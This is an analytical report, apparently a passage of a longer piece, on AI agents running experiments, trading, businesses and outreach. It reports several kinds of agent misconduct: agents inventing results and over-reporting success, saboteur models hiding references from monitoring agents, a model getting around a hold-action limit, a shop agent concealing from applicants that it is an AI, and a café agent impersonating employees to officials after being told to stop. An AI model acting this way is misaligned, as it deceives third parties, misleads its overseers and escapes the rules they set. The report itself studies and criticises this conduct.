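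One remark about a simulation doesn't show that the belief affected what the agent did next, and Tekofsky reports no such remarks behind the Heifer emails. Sage could compare how an agent acts after such a remark with how it acts at other times. A better test would be to run two copies of a model on the same goal and give only one convincing evidence that the people it contacts are real.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief that it was trapped also makes the model look less capable than it is, because an agent that thinks its computer is broken stops trying. Some of the Claude agents' results may be too low for the same reason, if they believed Gemini.

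### Are newer models more truthful?

In February 2026, Tekofsky wrote that the agents of late 2025 tended to be more truthful than those from earlier in the year. Unlike o3, she wrote, GPT-5.2 hadn't invented resources such as a phone or a budget. AI Digest also singles out older models when it warns researchers about misreporting.

More capable agents may also be better at deceiving when they try. In March 2026 Sage had the agents build a video game together while randomly chosen saboteurs tried to sneak in references to eggs. *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, each on its second try. The other agents were scanning the code for suspicious words, so Opus 4.6 hid its egg as a shape. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first refused to play the saboteur. Because Sage had asked for deception, the game reveals more about the agents'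 skill than about how honest they normally are.

The same game showed that the agents still accepted weak evidence from one another. DeepSeek-V3.2 decided that GPT-5 was a saboteur after "finding" the word "egg" in the pattern of blank spaces in its code. Every other agent voted with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologised, although it had never been a saboteur. Kozobarich adds that Sonnet 4.5 accidentally confessed in the chat to being a saboteur, then denied it. Opus 4.6 produced the logs, but some agents still began to doubt them, and the agent that had first spotted the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

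In late August 2026 the Village's organisers still saw large differences between models. In *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* they write that DeepSeek-V3.2 duped other agents at the highest rate they had been able to detect, and that the Gemini models "will casually make up data". They also describe Sonnet 4.6 refusing to go along when DeepSeek pressed a made-up performance measure on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other agents had not resisted o3's contact list in this way. AI Digest's AI-written profile *Gemini 3.1 Pro* calls that model the agent "most likely to report a victory a little early".

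None of these posts gives error rates that could be used to compare old and new models. The absence of another Heifer case isn't strong evidence of improvement either, since agents now need Sage's approval before they contact strangers and have far fewer chances to mislead them. Binksmith has suggested that researchers study, among other questions, which agents over-report their success the most. The published data includes about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and the screenshots from the agents' computers. A researcher could sample each model's claims to have finished something and check how many were true.

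## What happened when agents traded, bargained or ran a start-up with real money?

Checking whether an agent in the AI Village did what it reported can take hours of reading. A trading account is easier to check, because the balance shows whether the agent made money. In autumn 2025 the AI start-up Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000. Around the same time, a journalist staffed a company with agents, and Anthropic had agents haggle over its employees' belongings.

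### Alpha Arena

In the experiment described in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, six models traded six cryptocurrencies under the same instructions, which told them to maximise profit. Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model the latest prices, trading volumes and technical indicators, along with the state of its account. The model could bet that a coin would rise, bet that it would fall, close a bet, or do nothing. The models saw no news and no record of their earlier decisions beyond their open bets, and no human intervened.

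The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price and let a trader bet with borrowed money. A trader who puts up $1,000 and controls $20,000 worth of a coin has leverage of 20, the maximum in this contest. The contest lasted 17 days, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese overview that also gives the final returns:

| Model | Developer | Return |
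|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | +22.32% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | +4.89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | −30.81% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −56.71% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | −62.66% |

Together the models lost about $16,800 of their $60,000, or 28%.

### Why 17 days can't rank the traders

Nof1 published one of Claude's trades in full. On 19 October, with about $10,259 in its account, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026. The bet was worth almost $67,000, but at a leverage of 20 Claude put up only about $3,350 of its own money. It set the position to close automatically if the price rose to $111,000 or fell to $106,361. Before fees, the two possible results were:

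*gain = 0.62 × (111,000 − 108,026) ≈ $1,844*

*loss = 0.62 × (108,026 − 106,361) ≈ $1,032*

The price reached the upper limit after almost 16 hours. If it had first dropped by about 1.5%, Claude would have ended up $2,876 worse off, which is more than Qwen's winning profit. Without borrowed money, the same $3,350 would have earned about $92.

Shortly before that trade closed, Claude's account was up 22.96%, slightly more than Qwen's eventual winning return. Claude would have looked like a good trader if the contest had ended that morning.

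Some made-up numbers show how long a fair test would take. Suppose a trader with no skill makes 40 trades, each equally likely to win or lose $1,000. Qwen made 43 trades and Claude 38, according to Sina and Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*. The trader's average result is zero, but the typical spread around it (the standard deviation) is

*√40 × $1,000 ≈ $6,325*

All six models finished within $6,325 of where they started. A skilled trader who wins 55% of these bets would make $4,000 on average, which is still less than the spread. The expected profit grows with the number of trades, *n*, while the spread grows only with its square root. The profit reaches twice the spread when

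*0.1 × n = 2 × √n*

which gives *n* = 400. At Qwen's pace, that would take more than five months. It would take longer still if the trader held several coins at once, because cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, so five bets on rising prices are much like one big bet.

*Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) tested the same idea by simulating random trades in the six coins, with similar leverage and trading frequency. In late October, when Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, a random trader matched the best model's result about 10% of the time. The contest had six entrants, and the probability that at least one of six random traders would do that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, if their results were independent. Ross found that by the end of the contest, no model had done better than random.

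In trial runs, the models traded so often that fees consumed their small gains, so Nof1 introduced leverage and encouraged fewer, larger bets, which made luck more important. Nof1 acknowledged the small sample and said it did not want to name a permanent best trading model from a single run. Its founder, Jay Azhang, said in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* that the task was deliberately hard, since language models handle series of numbers badly and received little else.

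### Habits and later losses

Nof1 focused mainly on how the models traded, and some habits recurred across its trial runs. Claude rarely bet that a price would fall, Gemini 2.5 Pro traded the most, and Qwen made the largest bets. Qwen also reported the highest confidence, whether or not its trades went well.

Small changes to the prompt could alter the models' behaviour, though. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them as oldest to newest, despite a note explaining the order. In another trial, Nof1 limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to three "hold" actions in a row. Its reasoning included complaints about the limit, and it got around the rule without technically breaking it by using a different action to announce a trading plan, then going back to holding.

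In a follow-up contest in late 2025, eight models traded tokens tied to American technology stocks in four competitions, with $10,000 per model in each. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models lost about a third of the $320,000 total, and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Qwen had made 43 trades in the whole first contest but made 1,418 in one of these competitions, so even a model's trading habits may not carry over to a new market and a new prompt.

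The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests run by various organisers, and the median model made money in only two. Most of the contests were short, but together they are better evidence that the models weren't ready to trade alone than Nof1's first contest was. Some profitable trading agents may exist without being publicly known. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, points out that their owners would have good reason to keep them secret.

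Azhang told ThinkAdvisor that handing a language model money and letting it trade is "not a thing yet", and that a model needs sophisticated software around it to have a chance. His company plans to sell a system for building trading agents, so he has a commercial interest in the claim about software. Nof1 had not started its next season by late November 2026, according to Sina, so its results don't cover the newest models.

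### HurumoAI, a start-up staffed by agents

The journalist Evan Ratliff wanted to find out whether one person could build a company with AI employees, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted. He launched HurumoAI with five agents and the help of Matty Bohacek, a Stanford student, according to the Online Journalism Awards entry for Ratliff's podcast, *Shell Game*. Ratliff and Bohacek built the agents with Lindy, a service for creating AI assistants, and other commercial tools. Ratliff told Scientific American that everyone else at the company, including its co-founders, was an agent. The agents, including the chief executive, Kyle Law, communicated by email, on Slack and in meetings.

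After three months of programming, the company had a working prototype of its product, according to Futurism, which draws on Ratliff's article in *Wired*. The agents also made up details about their own lives. They chatted about their weekends, and Kyle claimed to have studied at Stanford, according to a summary of an interview on the podcast Practical AI. Agents in the AI Village, by contrast, mostly invented results. Ratliff had given his agents human names and jobs, and a model playing a start-up founder may well add the kind of education that founders often mention. The claim did no harm when Kyle made it to Ratliff, who knew it was false, but an investor might have relied on it.

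Ratliff once joked that the team should have an offsite, or work trip. The agents took this as a task. One of them, Ash, proposed strategy sessions "with ocean views", and the others joined in. Ratliff left Slack to do some work, and the agents kept planning until they had used up $30 of credits he had bought to run them.

According to the summary of the podcast episode *Outdoor Debugging* (Ratliff, 2025), such behaviour comes from the agents' tendency to respond too much to any trigger. In a group chat, each reply can become a new trigger. If five agents answer one message, and each answer prompts the other four to reply, the first round has 5 messages, the second 20 and the third 80. Real agents won't all answer everything, but the conversation keeps growing as long as each message draws more than one reply on average. A person would eventually get bored or go home, and stop replying. Ratliff's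 episode notes for *Shell Game* describe getting agents to stop acting like employees as "something else entirely" from getting them to start.

Kyle also dealt with people outside the company without being asked. Shell Game's *Kyle vs. the World* features a webinar on "the AI social agent revolution" that he had signed up for on his own, and his replies to fan mail. According to the summary of Ratliff (2025), in *Winners Win*, Ratliff had doubts about Kyle's leadership but decided that Kyle had to remain chief executive. Kyle kept his job partly because LinkedIn had flagged other agents' profiles as bots.

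These stories show that such things can happen but not how often, because a podcast features the most entertaining moments. The agents were also less independent than the stories suggest. Ratliff said on another podcast, kill switch, that he had spent "a lot of time constraining them".

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell personal belongings for them in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how the agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's system prompt. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack for a week without consulting the employees.

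The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and exchanged the goods. One man's agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Another agent, whose owner had let it buy itself a gift, paid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, an agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home.

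Anthropic secretly ran the market four times with the same people and belongings. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. Only one of the runs in which every agent used Opus led to real exchanges.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences were fairly large. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. People whose agent was Haiku also completed about two fewer deals each.

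These figures give a rough idea of what a weaker agent would cost. Each deal involves two people, so 186 deals among 69 people come to about 5.4 per person. If half of them are sales and half purchases, the loss from worse prices is

*2.7 × ($2.68 + $2.45) ≈ $14*

per person, in a market where everyone had $100 to spend. The missing deals may matter as much. A worse price moves money from one colleague to another, but when a sale falls through, the seller keeps something they don't want and the buyer goes without something they do. Anthropic cautions that its price estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities, since it did not assign the deals at random.

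The instructions people gave their agents mattered less. Agents told to bargain hard sold items for about $6 more, but nearly all of that difference came from the higher asking prices their owners had set. These agents did not pay less when buying.

Participants didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker model. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. They also ranked the results of all four runs without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run.

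It is less certain that the participants couldn't tell the difference. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. People were also comparing different bundles of goods, and someone who got a book they wanted might reasonably ignore a few lost dollars. Outside an experiment, though, people would see only one result and have even less chance of noticing a difference.

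### Who could lose money, and had they agreed?

| Experiment | Who bore the main financial risk | What they could lose | Had they agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first contest | Nof1 | Its $60,000 stake | Yes |
| HurumoAI | Ratliff | What he spent on the company | Yes |
| Project Deal | Anthropic and 69 employees | Anthropic's $6,900 in budgets, and belongings sold too cheaply | Yes, though the employees didn't know about the comparison of models |

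In Alpha Arena, the money the models lost went to other traders and to the exchange in fees. When a model won a bet, someone else on the exchange lost. Those traders had chosen a risky market full of strangers, but they had not necessarily agreed to bet against an AI. Other people gambled on the contest through the prediction market Polymarket. Ross lost a bet of about a dollar that Grok would finish last.

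Project Deal's participants accepted a more unusual risk by letting their agents sell their things without asking first. Anthropic says agents shouldn't work this way outside an experiment. It reduced the risk by asking people beforehand what they would accept and by giving them the money to spend. The secret comparison could not cost anyone money, because Anthropic never carried out the deals Haiku made.

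Ratliff's $30 was a small cost, and he got a good story from it. More than 300 people risked their time by applying for an internship at HurumoAI, and according to Ratliff they all knew they would be dealing with AI agents. The people Kyle could email had not necessarily agreed to anything, though some, such as the fans, had written to him first.

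## What happened when agents were given leases and human employees?

Ratliff managed a staff of agents. In 2026 Andon Labs put agents in charge of human staff, first at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and then at a café in Stockholm. The customers of its office vending machines knew a lot about AI and could get snacks elsewhere if the agent failed. A shop on a public street, however, needs someone to unlock the door each morning, and its staff need to be paid.

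Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the shop, gave the agent $100,000, and told it to make a profit. The café's agent got about $21,000 and similarly brief instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly, and work out the details.

### Opening a shop and a café

The shop's agent, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had a company credit card, a phone line, email, internet access and security cameras, according to AI Directory. Luna told Sherwood News that it also used Square for checkout and Gusto for personnel. It decided to open a boutique, found painters and furniture contractors on Yelp, commissioned a mural, and set the prices and opening hours. It stocked candles, prints, games, branded merchandise and books, including *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about advanced AI.

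Luna couldn't stock shelves or stop shoplifters, so it advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and hired two people. It didn't tell them it was an AI. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarises Andon Labs' launch post, says Luna withheld this when it judged that disclosing it would hurt its chances of hiring someone.

Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while attendants such as Felix Johnson, the store lead, greet customers and restock shelves. Customers can speak to Luna on a corded telephone near the checkout.

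Mona, the café's agent, runs on Google's Gemini. When it needed a barista, it posted job listings, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, as Fortune reports. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, adds that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. It sends the baristas their instructions on Slack. (The next section covers its dealings with the police and with suppliers.)

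This is more than any agent in the AI Village had managed in 2025, when a group of them failed to book a venue for a party. Setting up a business mostly means filling in forms and writing to people, which suits a language model, but running the business day to day went much less well.

### The money

| Date in 2026 | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $100,000 in March | About $21,000, with opening in mid-April |
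| Early May | No figure | About $5,700 in sales, under $5,000 of the budget left |
| Mid-August | $61,186 left, no profit | No figure |
| September | No customers during a reporter's visit | No figure |
| November | No figure | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days |

Less than two weeks after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Around the same time, Luna published *On Running a Real Business*, which reported growing revenue, deals to sell local artists' work on consignment, and a new book club. Luna also wrote that the novelty "brings people in once" and that quality would have to bring them back. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to an account by the news site SFGate, which visited in September and found no customers there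 and a shop that was losing money fast.

The August balance comes from LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a newsletter that an AI agent apparently writes, so it needs some caution. It is at least plausible given the rent, which The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts at $7,500 a month. Over five months:

*fall in the balance = $100,000 − $61,186 = $38,814*

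*rent = 5 × $7,500 = $37,500*

If the rent came out of this account, sales must have covered almost all the stock, decoration and wages. That seems unlikely for a shop with so few customers. Two full-time workers at an assumed wage of $20 an hour would cost almost $7,000 a month. Andon Labs may be paying the wages or some other large cost separately, in which case the shop is losing more than its balance shows.

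Even at the reported rate, the remaining money would last about eight months, with nearly two years of the lease still to run. The full lease costs $270,000, more than Luna's starting budget, so Luna had to build a profitable business within about a year. Many human shopkeepers would also find that hard. Without a similar shop under a human manager for comparison, it's difficult to say how much of the loss comes from Luna's decisions and how much from opening a boutique on an expensive street.

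The café's sales seem to have fallen sharply. In early May, about three weeks after opening, it was taking roughly $270 a day. Ten purchases would have to average $27 each to bring in that much, which is a lot for coffee and a sandwich. The decline may have started early. A social media post by Sensemaker puts sales for the first two weeks at 44,000 kronor, or between $4,000 and $5,000, which would make the third week noticeably slower.

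By November, Mona's computing costs matched or exceeded the day's revenue on many days, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. The main problem is probably a lack of customers. Nine purchases at $8 come to $72, which wouldn't pay one barista for a full day, so the café would lose money even if the model were free. A human manager would cost more than the model does. Less than $5,000 was left in May, so Andon Labs has presumably put in more money since then.

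### Eggs, gloves and tomatoes

Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window. Once an old order no longer fits in it, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

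An agent that can't see its earlier orders can buy far too much, even if each order looks reasonable at the time. Suppose someone mentions that the café needs gloves, and Mona buys 500. A few days later, newer messages have pushed that order out of its context window, so when gloves come up again, Mona buys another 500. After six such orders, the café has 3,000 gloves. The same problem could leave the café with too much bread or too little, because an agent that can't see yesterday's order may repeat it or assume that it has already placed one.

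Forgetting explains the eggs less well. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. Mona had less to forget then, in the first week of stocking, though a list of the kitchen's equipment might already have dropped out of its context window. But Mona had the relevant facts once the staff said that they couldn't cook the eggs, and it still suggested the high-speed oven. They had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also remembered that fresh tomatoes were going off but chose a bad solution, ordering 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for sandwiches.

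Mona's mistakes with the gloves and the eggs probably reflect two different faults. Requiring Mona to check a stock list before each order would have prevented the mistake with the gloves, much as the required price checks helped Claudius. Asking a barista first would have prevented the egg order, but a stock list would not, because it would have correctly shown that the café had no eggs.

The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". Landymore blames needless supplies for using up more than three quarters of the budget. That is surely too harsh, because gloves and napkins are cheap and, according to InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), much of the money went on one-off setup costs. The napkins will also keep, and at ten purchases a day and one napkin each, they should last about 20 months.

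### Bosses who couldn't say no

Both agents tended to grant their employees' requests, much as Claudius had granted discounts to customers. According to LobsterBlog's summary of Andon Labs' research on four months at the two businesses, Luna and Mona approved every request for time off. Seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice, and granting them left the store closed. The agents paid above the market rate and offered more when people asked. One of them offered to send an employee money through Venmo, although it had no Venmo account.

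One worker asked to work every day in May to save up for a car, and Luna agreed. Luna later wrote, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." LobsterBlog says the arrangement broke California labour law, but doesn't say which rule. Laws on working hours exist partly because people who need money will ask for more work than is good for them, so a manager who grants every request can't be relied on to follow those laws.

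### The dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that an AI boss had fired a human employee, the first such firing the company knew of. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

Luna wrote a handbook six days before it hired anyone. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises The Decoder's report, the handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and for dismissal if the lateness continued. Then the handbook disappeared from Luna's memory. The employee kept arriving late, and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals.

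Six was already twice the number needed for a warning, if at least three fell within the same 30 days. Without the handbook, Luna had no rule to apply, so better records alone would not have been enough.

*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems. The employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then reversed its decision, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the shop unattended.

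Andon Labs eventually stepped in, and a staff member asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. The staff member replied that the employee had already had warnings, and after more prompting Luna recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised telling the employee in a conversation, so a human had to do it.

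The accounts disagree about those earlier warnings. Stan (2026) writes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had given progressively stronger warnings and arranged extra training over several months. According to LobsterBlog, employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna told them "no worries" every time. Under the handbook, an employee who had never had a formal warning should have got one next. So if LobsterBlog is right, Luna's first answer was correct and a human talked it into changing that answer. If Stan is right, Luna had forgotten both its own warnings and the handbook, and the human supplied facts it needed.

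The title of Perrigo (2026), *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, is misleading. Luna had let the lateness continue for months, and nothing suggests that it would have acted without the humans. Petersson has described Andon Labs' businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but here humans raised the question, argued with Luna's first answer and carried out its second. Andon Labs disclosed some of this and acknowledged that Luna had "needed a nudge".

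The human review also protected the employee less than it might seem to, because the company that reviewed Luna's recommendation had also prompted it. According to LobsterBlog, the staff member had even made clear that they wanted the employee dismissed. Luna readily agreed to other requests, so it's not very surprising that it agreed to this one. A reviewer who hadn't taken part in the conversation would have been a better safeguard, because they might have come to a different conclusion.

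Luna then hurried to fill the vacancy. It recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and who may not have been qualified.

Petersson told one interviewer that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner than Luna did. He told another that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless", so Luna's successors may be less lenient. LobsterBlog cites some evidence of this trend from Andon Labs' tests, in which models faced trade-offs between a business and its staff. GLM 5.2 sided with the employees 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. These were only scenarios, but they suggest that a company could change how it treats its workers just by switching models. Luna's own model may have changed, since Stan says it was Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the dismissal and TechFeed names Opus 4.8.

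### What protects the staff, and what they think

Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs everyone who works at Andon Market, with guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protections. The company wrote in its launch post that "No one’s livelihood depends on an AI’s judgment alone", but added "For now."

This means that if Luna misses payroll or runs out of money, Andon Labs still owes the workers their wages, and if Luna breaks the law, a company can be held responsible. An academic at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, quoted by InternetUA, worries about who is responsible when an AI manages a business without a proper organisation around it. But the arrangement doesn't give the workers job security, because California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. For the employee who was late, the main safeguard against dismissal was the human review.

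Other concerns are about how Luna manages people day to day. SUCCESS's *What an AI Boss Gets Right—and Where It Falls Dangerously Short* (2026) reports that it reviewed security-camera footage of an employee. A human manager can do that too, but rarely has time to watch much of it, whereas an agent could in principle check every hour of every shift. (Luna, which missed most of one employee's late arrivals, was evidently not doing so.)

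SFist, the site Barmann writes for, ran a headline in April saying that Luna was paying female employees less. With two or three employees, a difference in pay could easily come from experience or hours. It could also come from Luna's habit of offering more to anyone who asked. A manager who does this will pay confident bargainers more than equally good workers who accept the first offer, even without considering their gender. As the employer, Andon Labs can prevent this only if someone there compares the wages.

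Andon Labs says AI bosses may become common and that it's better to study them now, including when they dismiss people, which it calls one of the most sensitive parts of the employment relationship. Barmann sees the shop mainly as a marketing tool but thinks it could be an early sign of what happens at ordinary businesses.

Workers disagree about what it's like to have an AI boss. ynet's *לראשונה* (2026) reports that some employees found it nauseating and disgusting, but doesn't make clear who they were. According to The Hustle, employees and Andon Labs describe the AI bosses as "kind, but sometimes dumb". A part-time employee who had been at the shop from the start told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I’ve ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal hadn't unsettled him, since he had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with.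 He was more worried that Luna wasn't making the shop any money.

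## Who outside the experiments was affected, and had they agreed to it?

Andon Market's employees had at least applied to work there. Other people dealt with the agents without having signed up, and some first heard of the experiment when an agent messaged them. The best-documented case began on 22 December 2025, when Binksmith gave the ten agents then in the AI Village the holiday goal of doing random acts of kindness.

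### A week of thank-you emails

Binksmith asked the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) gives his message in full, followed by an AI-written summary of what happened.

Several agents decided to thank people by email. On the first day Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 emails to software developers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. Haiku later emailed famous people, including Linus Torvalds, who created the operating system Linux, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. By Christmas Day the count of acts had reached 157, although it isn't clear whether this was Haiku's total or the whole group's.

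The agents checked that each email had gone out by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then confirming that the Sent folder contained one more email. But Binksmith had asked for evidence that people appreciated the emails. The only confirmed positive response by Christmas was a warm reply from Laurie Blake, who runs a chair-caning business in Canada.

The goal was partly to blame because it rewarded large numbers and required confirmation, so each recipient had to reply to the email as well as read it. The agents could also help people who had asked for it, and Tekofsky reports that some did, by answering viewers' requests or giving technical support.

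### The email to Rob Pike

In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) used the Village's public transcripts to reconstruct how one of these emails came about. On Christmas morning, Opus 4.5 was emailing well-known programmers. It wrote to Anders Hejlsberg at Microsoft at 10:14 Pacific time and to Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, at 10:28. Then it chose Rob Pike, one of the creators of the language Go.

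Opus found Pike's email address on GitHub, where Go's developers publish their code. Each change to the code includes its author's email address, which GitHub displays if someone adds ".patch" to the change's URL. According to AI Digest's summary, Opus had discovered the day before that this works even for people who hide their address on their profile. The address was technically public, but that doesn't mean Pike had invited strangers to use it.

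Opus needed several sessions to fill in the address, the subject and the text, and sent the email at 10:43. In it, Opus thanked Pike for Go, the operating system Plan 9 and the text encoding UTF-8, and for showing that the best solutions often come from removing complexity. Opus signed it with its own name and the Village's. The email ended with a notice that Pike was dealing with an AI system whose conversations go online by default.

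Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky, with a reply to the people whose "vile machines thank me for striving for simpler software". He wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been this angry.

Two other recipients complained to the agents directly. Van Rossum wrote "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov wrote that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked Opus to confirm that it had raised the subject with the whole Village.

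The agents probably read both complaints on 26 December, after Opus had emailed Pike, because an agent's comment on them mentions a new policy of Binksmith's that dates from that day. In AI Digest's summary, Opus reads them at 10:10 on Christmas morning, but van Rossum couldn't have complained 18 minutes before Opus wrote to him. The timing matters because emailing Pike half an hour after learning that its thanks were unwelcome would have been much worse than a misjudgement.

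Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) is sympathetic to Pike but points out that he once did something similar. In the 1980s he designed a program that posted machine-generated text in a singles group on Usenet, an early network of discussion forums, and many readers thought a real person had written it. They hadn't agreed to this either, and unlike Pike, they weren't told that the text came from a machine. This makes Pike's position a little awkward but doesn't weaken the complaints from Abramov and van Rossum.

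On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. They stopped at once and wrote a guide to "consent-centric kindness", to which GPT-5.1 contributed the line "Kindness without the option to say 'no thanks' is just pressure with a smile." They explained the problem so well as soon as someone pointed it out that they probably already understood consent but hadn't applied it while they were counting emails.

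### Who should decide to contact a stranger?

Willison called the Village an interesting test of what the latest models do with abstract goals, but he objected to an experiment that wastes the time of people who had nothing to do with it. Sage had already published an account of the false claims in the agents' emails about Heifer, which Willison thought missed the point. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes, so the real problem was letting them send unsolicited email to real people without human review. He said that taking up a stranger's time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision, driven by human judgement".

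He also criticised the signature. Some people who saw the name "Claude Opus 4.5" were outraged that Anthropic would send such emails, although Anthropic had no part in running the experiment.

Binksmith replied on Twitter that Sage wanted to know how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and that the agents need to interact with the real world to do them. He wrote that Sage hadn't "really grappled with" the question because the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently. He conceded that Sage probably should have changed the instructions sooner, when the agents began emailing organisations about poverty, but he still thought the emails had wasted very little time. He said Sage was changing the rule because Pike had had such a bad experience and other people had reacted more negatively than Sage had predicted.

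The concession was justified, because Sage had published its account of about 300 attempted emails on 21 November, a month before it set a goal that encouraged agents to approach as many people as possible. Binksmith is probably right about the time, since a short thank-you note takes a minute to read. But that only answers part of Willison's objection, because people can resent being thanked by a machine even if they can delete the email in seconds.

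It is less certain that a human reviewer would have stopped the email to Pike. The draft was polite and, unlike the emails about Heifer, contained no obvious falsehoods. Sage's staff misjudged how people would react, so one of them might well have approved it. A reviewer would have been more likely to object after reading fifty similar drafts. Human review also limits how many messages agents can send, because reviewers can read only so many.

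### The café, the police and the suppliers

Willison raised the issue again in May 2026, when Andon Labs described its Stockholm café. Mona had applied for the café's outdoor seating permit through an online police service, enclosing a sketch of the site that it had generated without ever having seen the street outside. The police sent the application back for revision. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order.

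Willison thought this was much worse than an unwanted thank-you note. Pike could delete his email, but an official has to deal with an application, and a supplier has to work out which of several messages describes the order the customer wants. He argued that a person should approve any agent action that affects people outside the experiment.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports a more serious case. Mona used an Andon Labs employee's name to email alcohol licensing officials, reasoning that they would respond faster to a human. After being told to stop, it did the same with another employee's name. This misled the officials about who was writing to them and put two people's names on emails they hadn't written. Mona's reasoning makes this look more like deliberate deception, and less like confusion, than most of the false claims in the AI Village.

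Other incidents wasted people's time without misleading them. Mona placed ten orders with one supplier within 48 hours. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a delivery that Mona scheduled for 5 a.m. on a Sunday. The driver had no key or door code and could not leave the boxes.

Anonymous commenters on Hacker News disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that suppliers can charge for late changes or drop a bad customer, while the police have to deal with everyone. Another suspected that the police often return plans from small businesses anyway. A third, replying to a similar point, wrote that both sides normally have to put in some effort, but only one does when the other is an agent.

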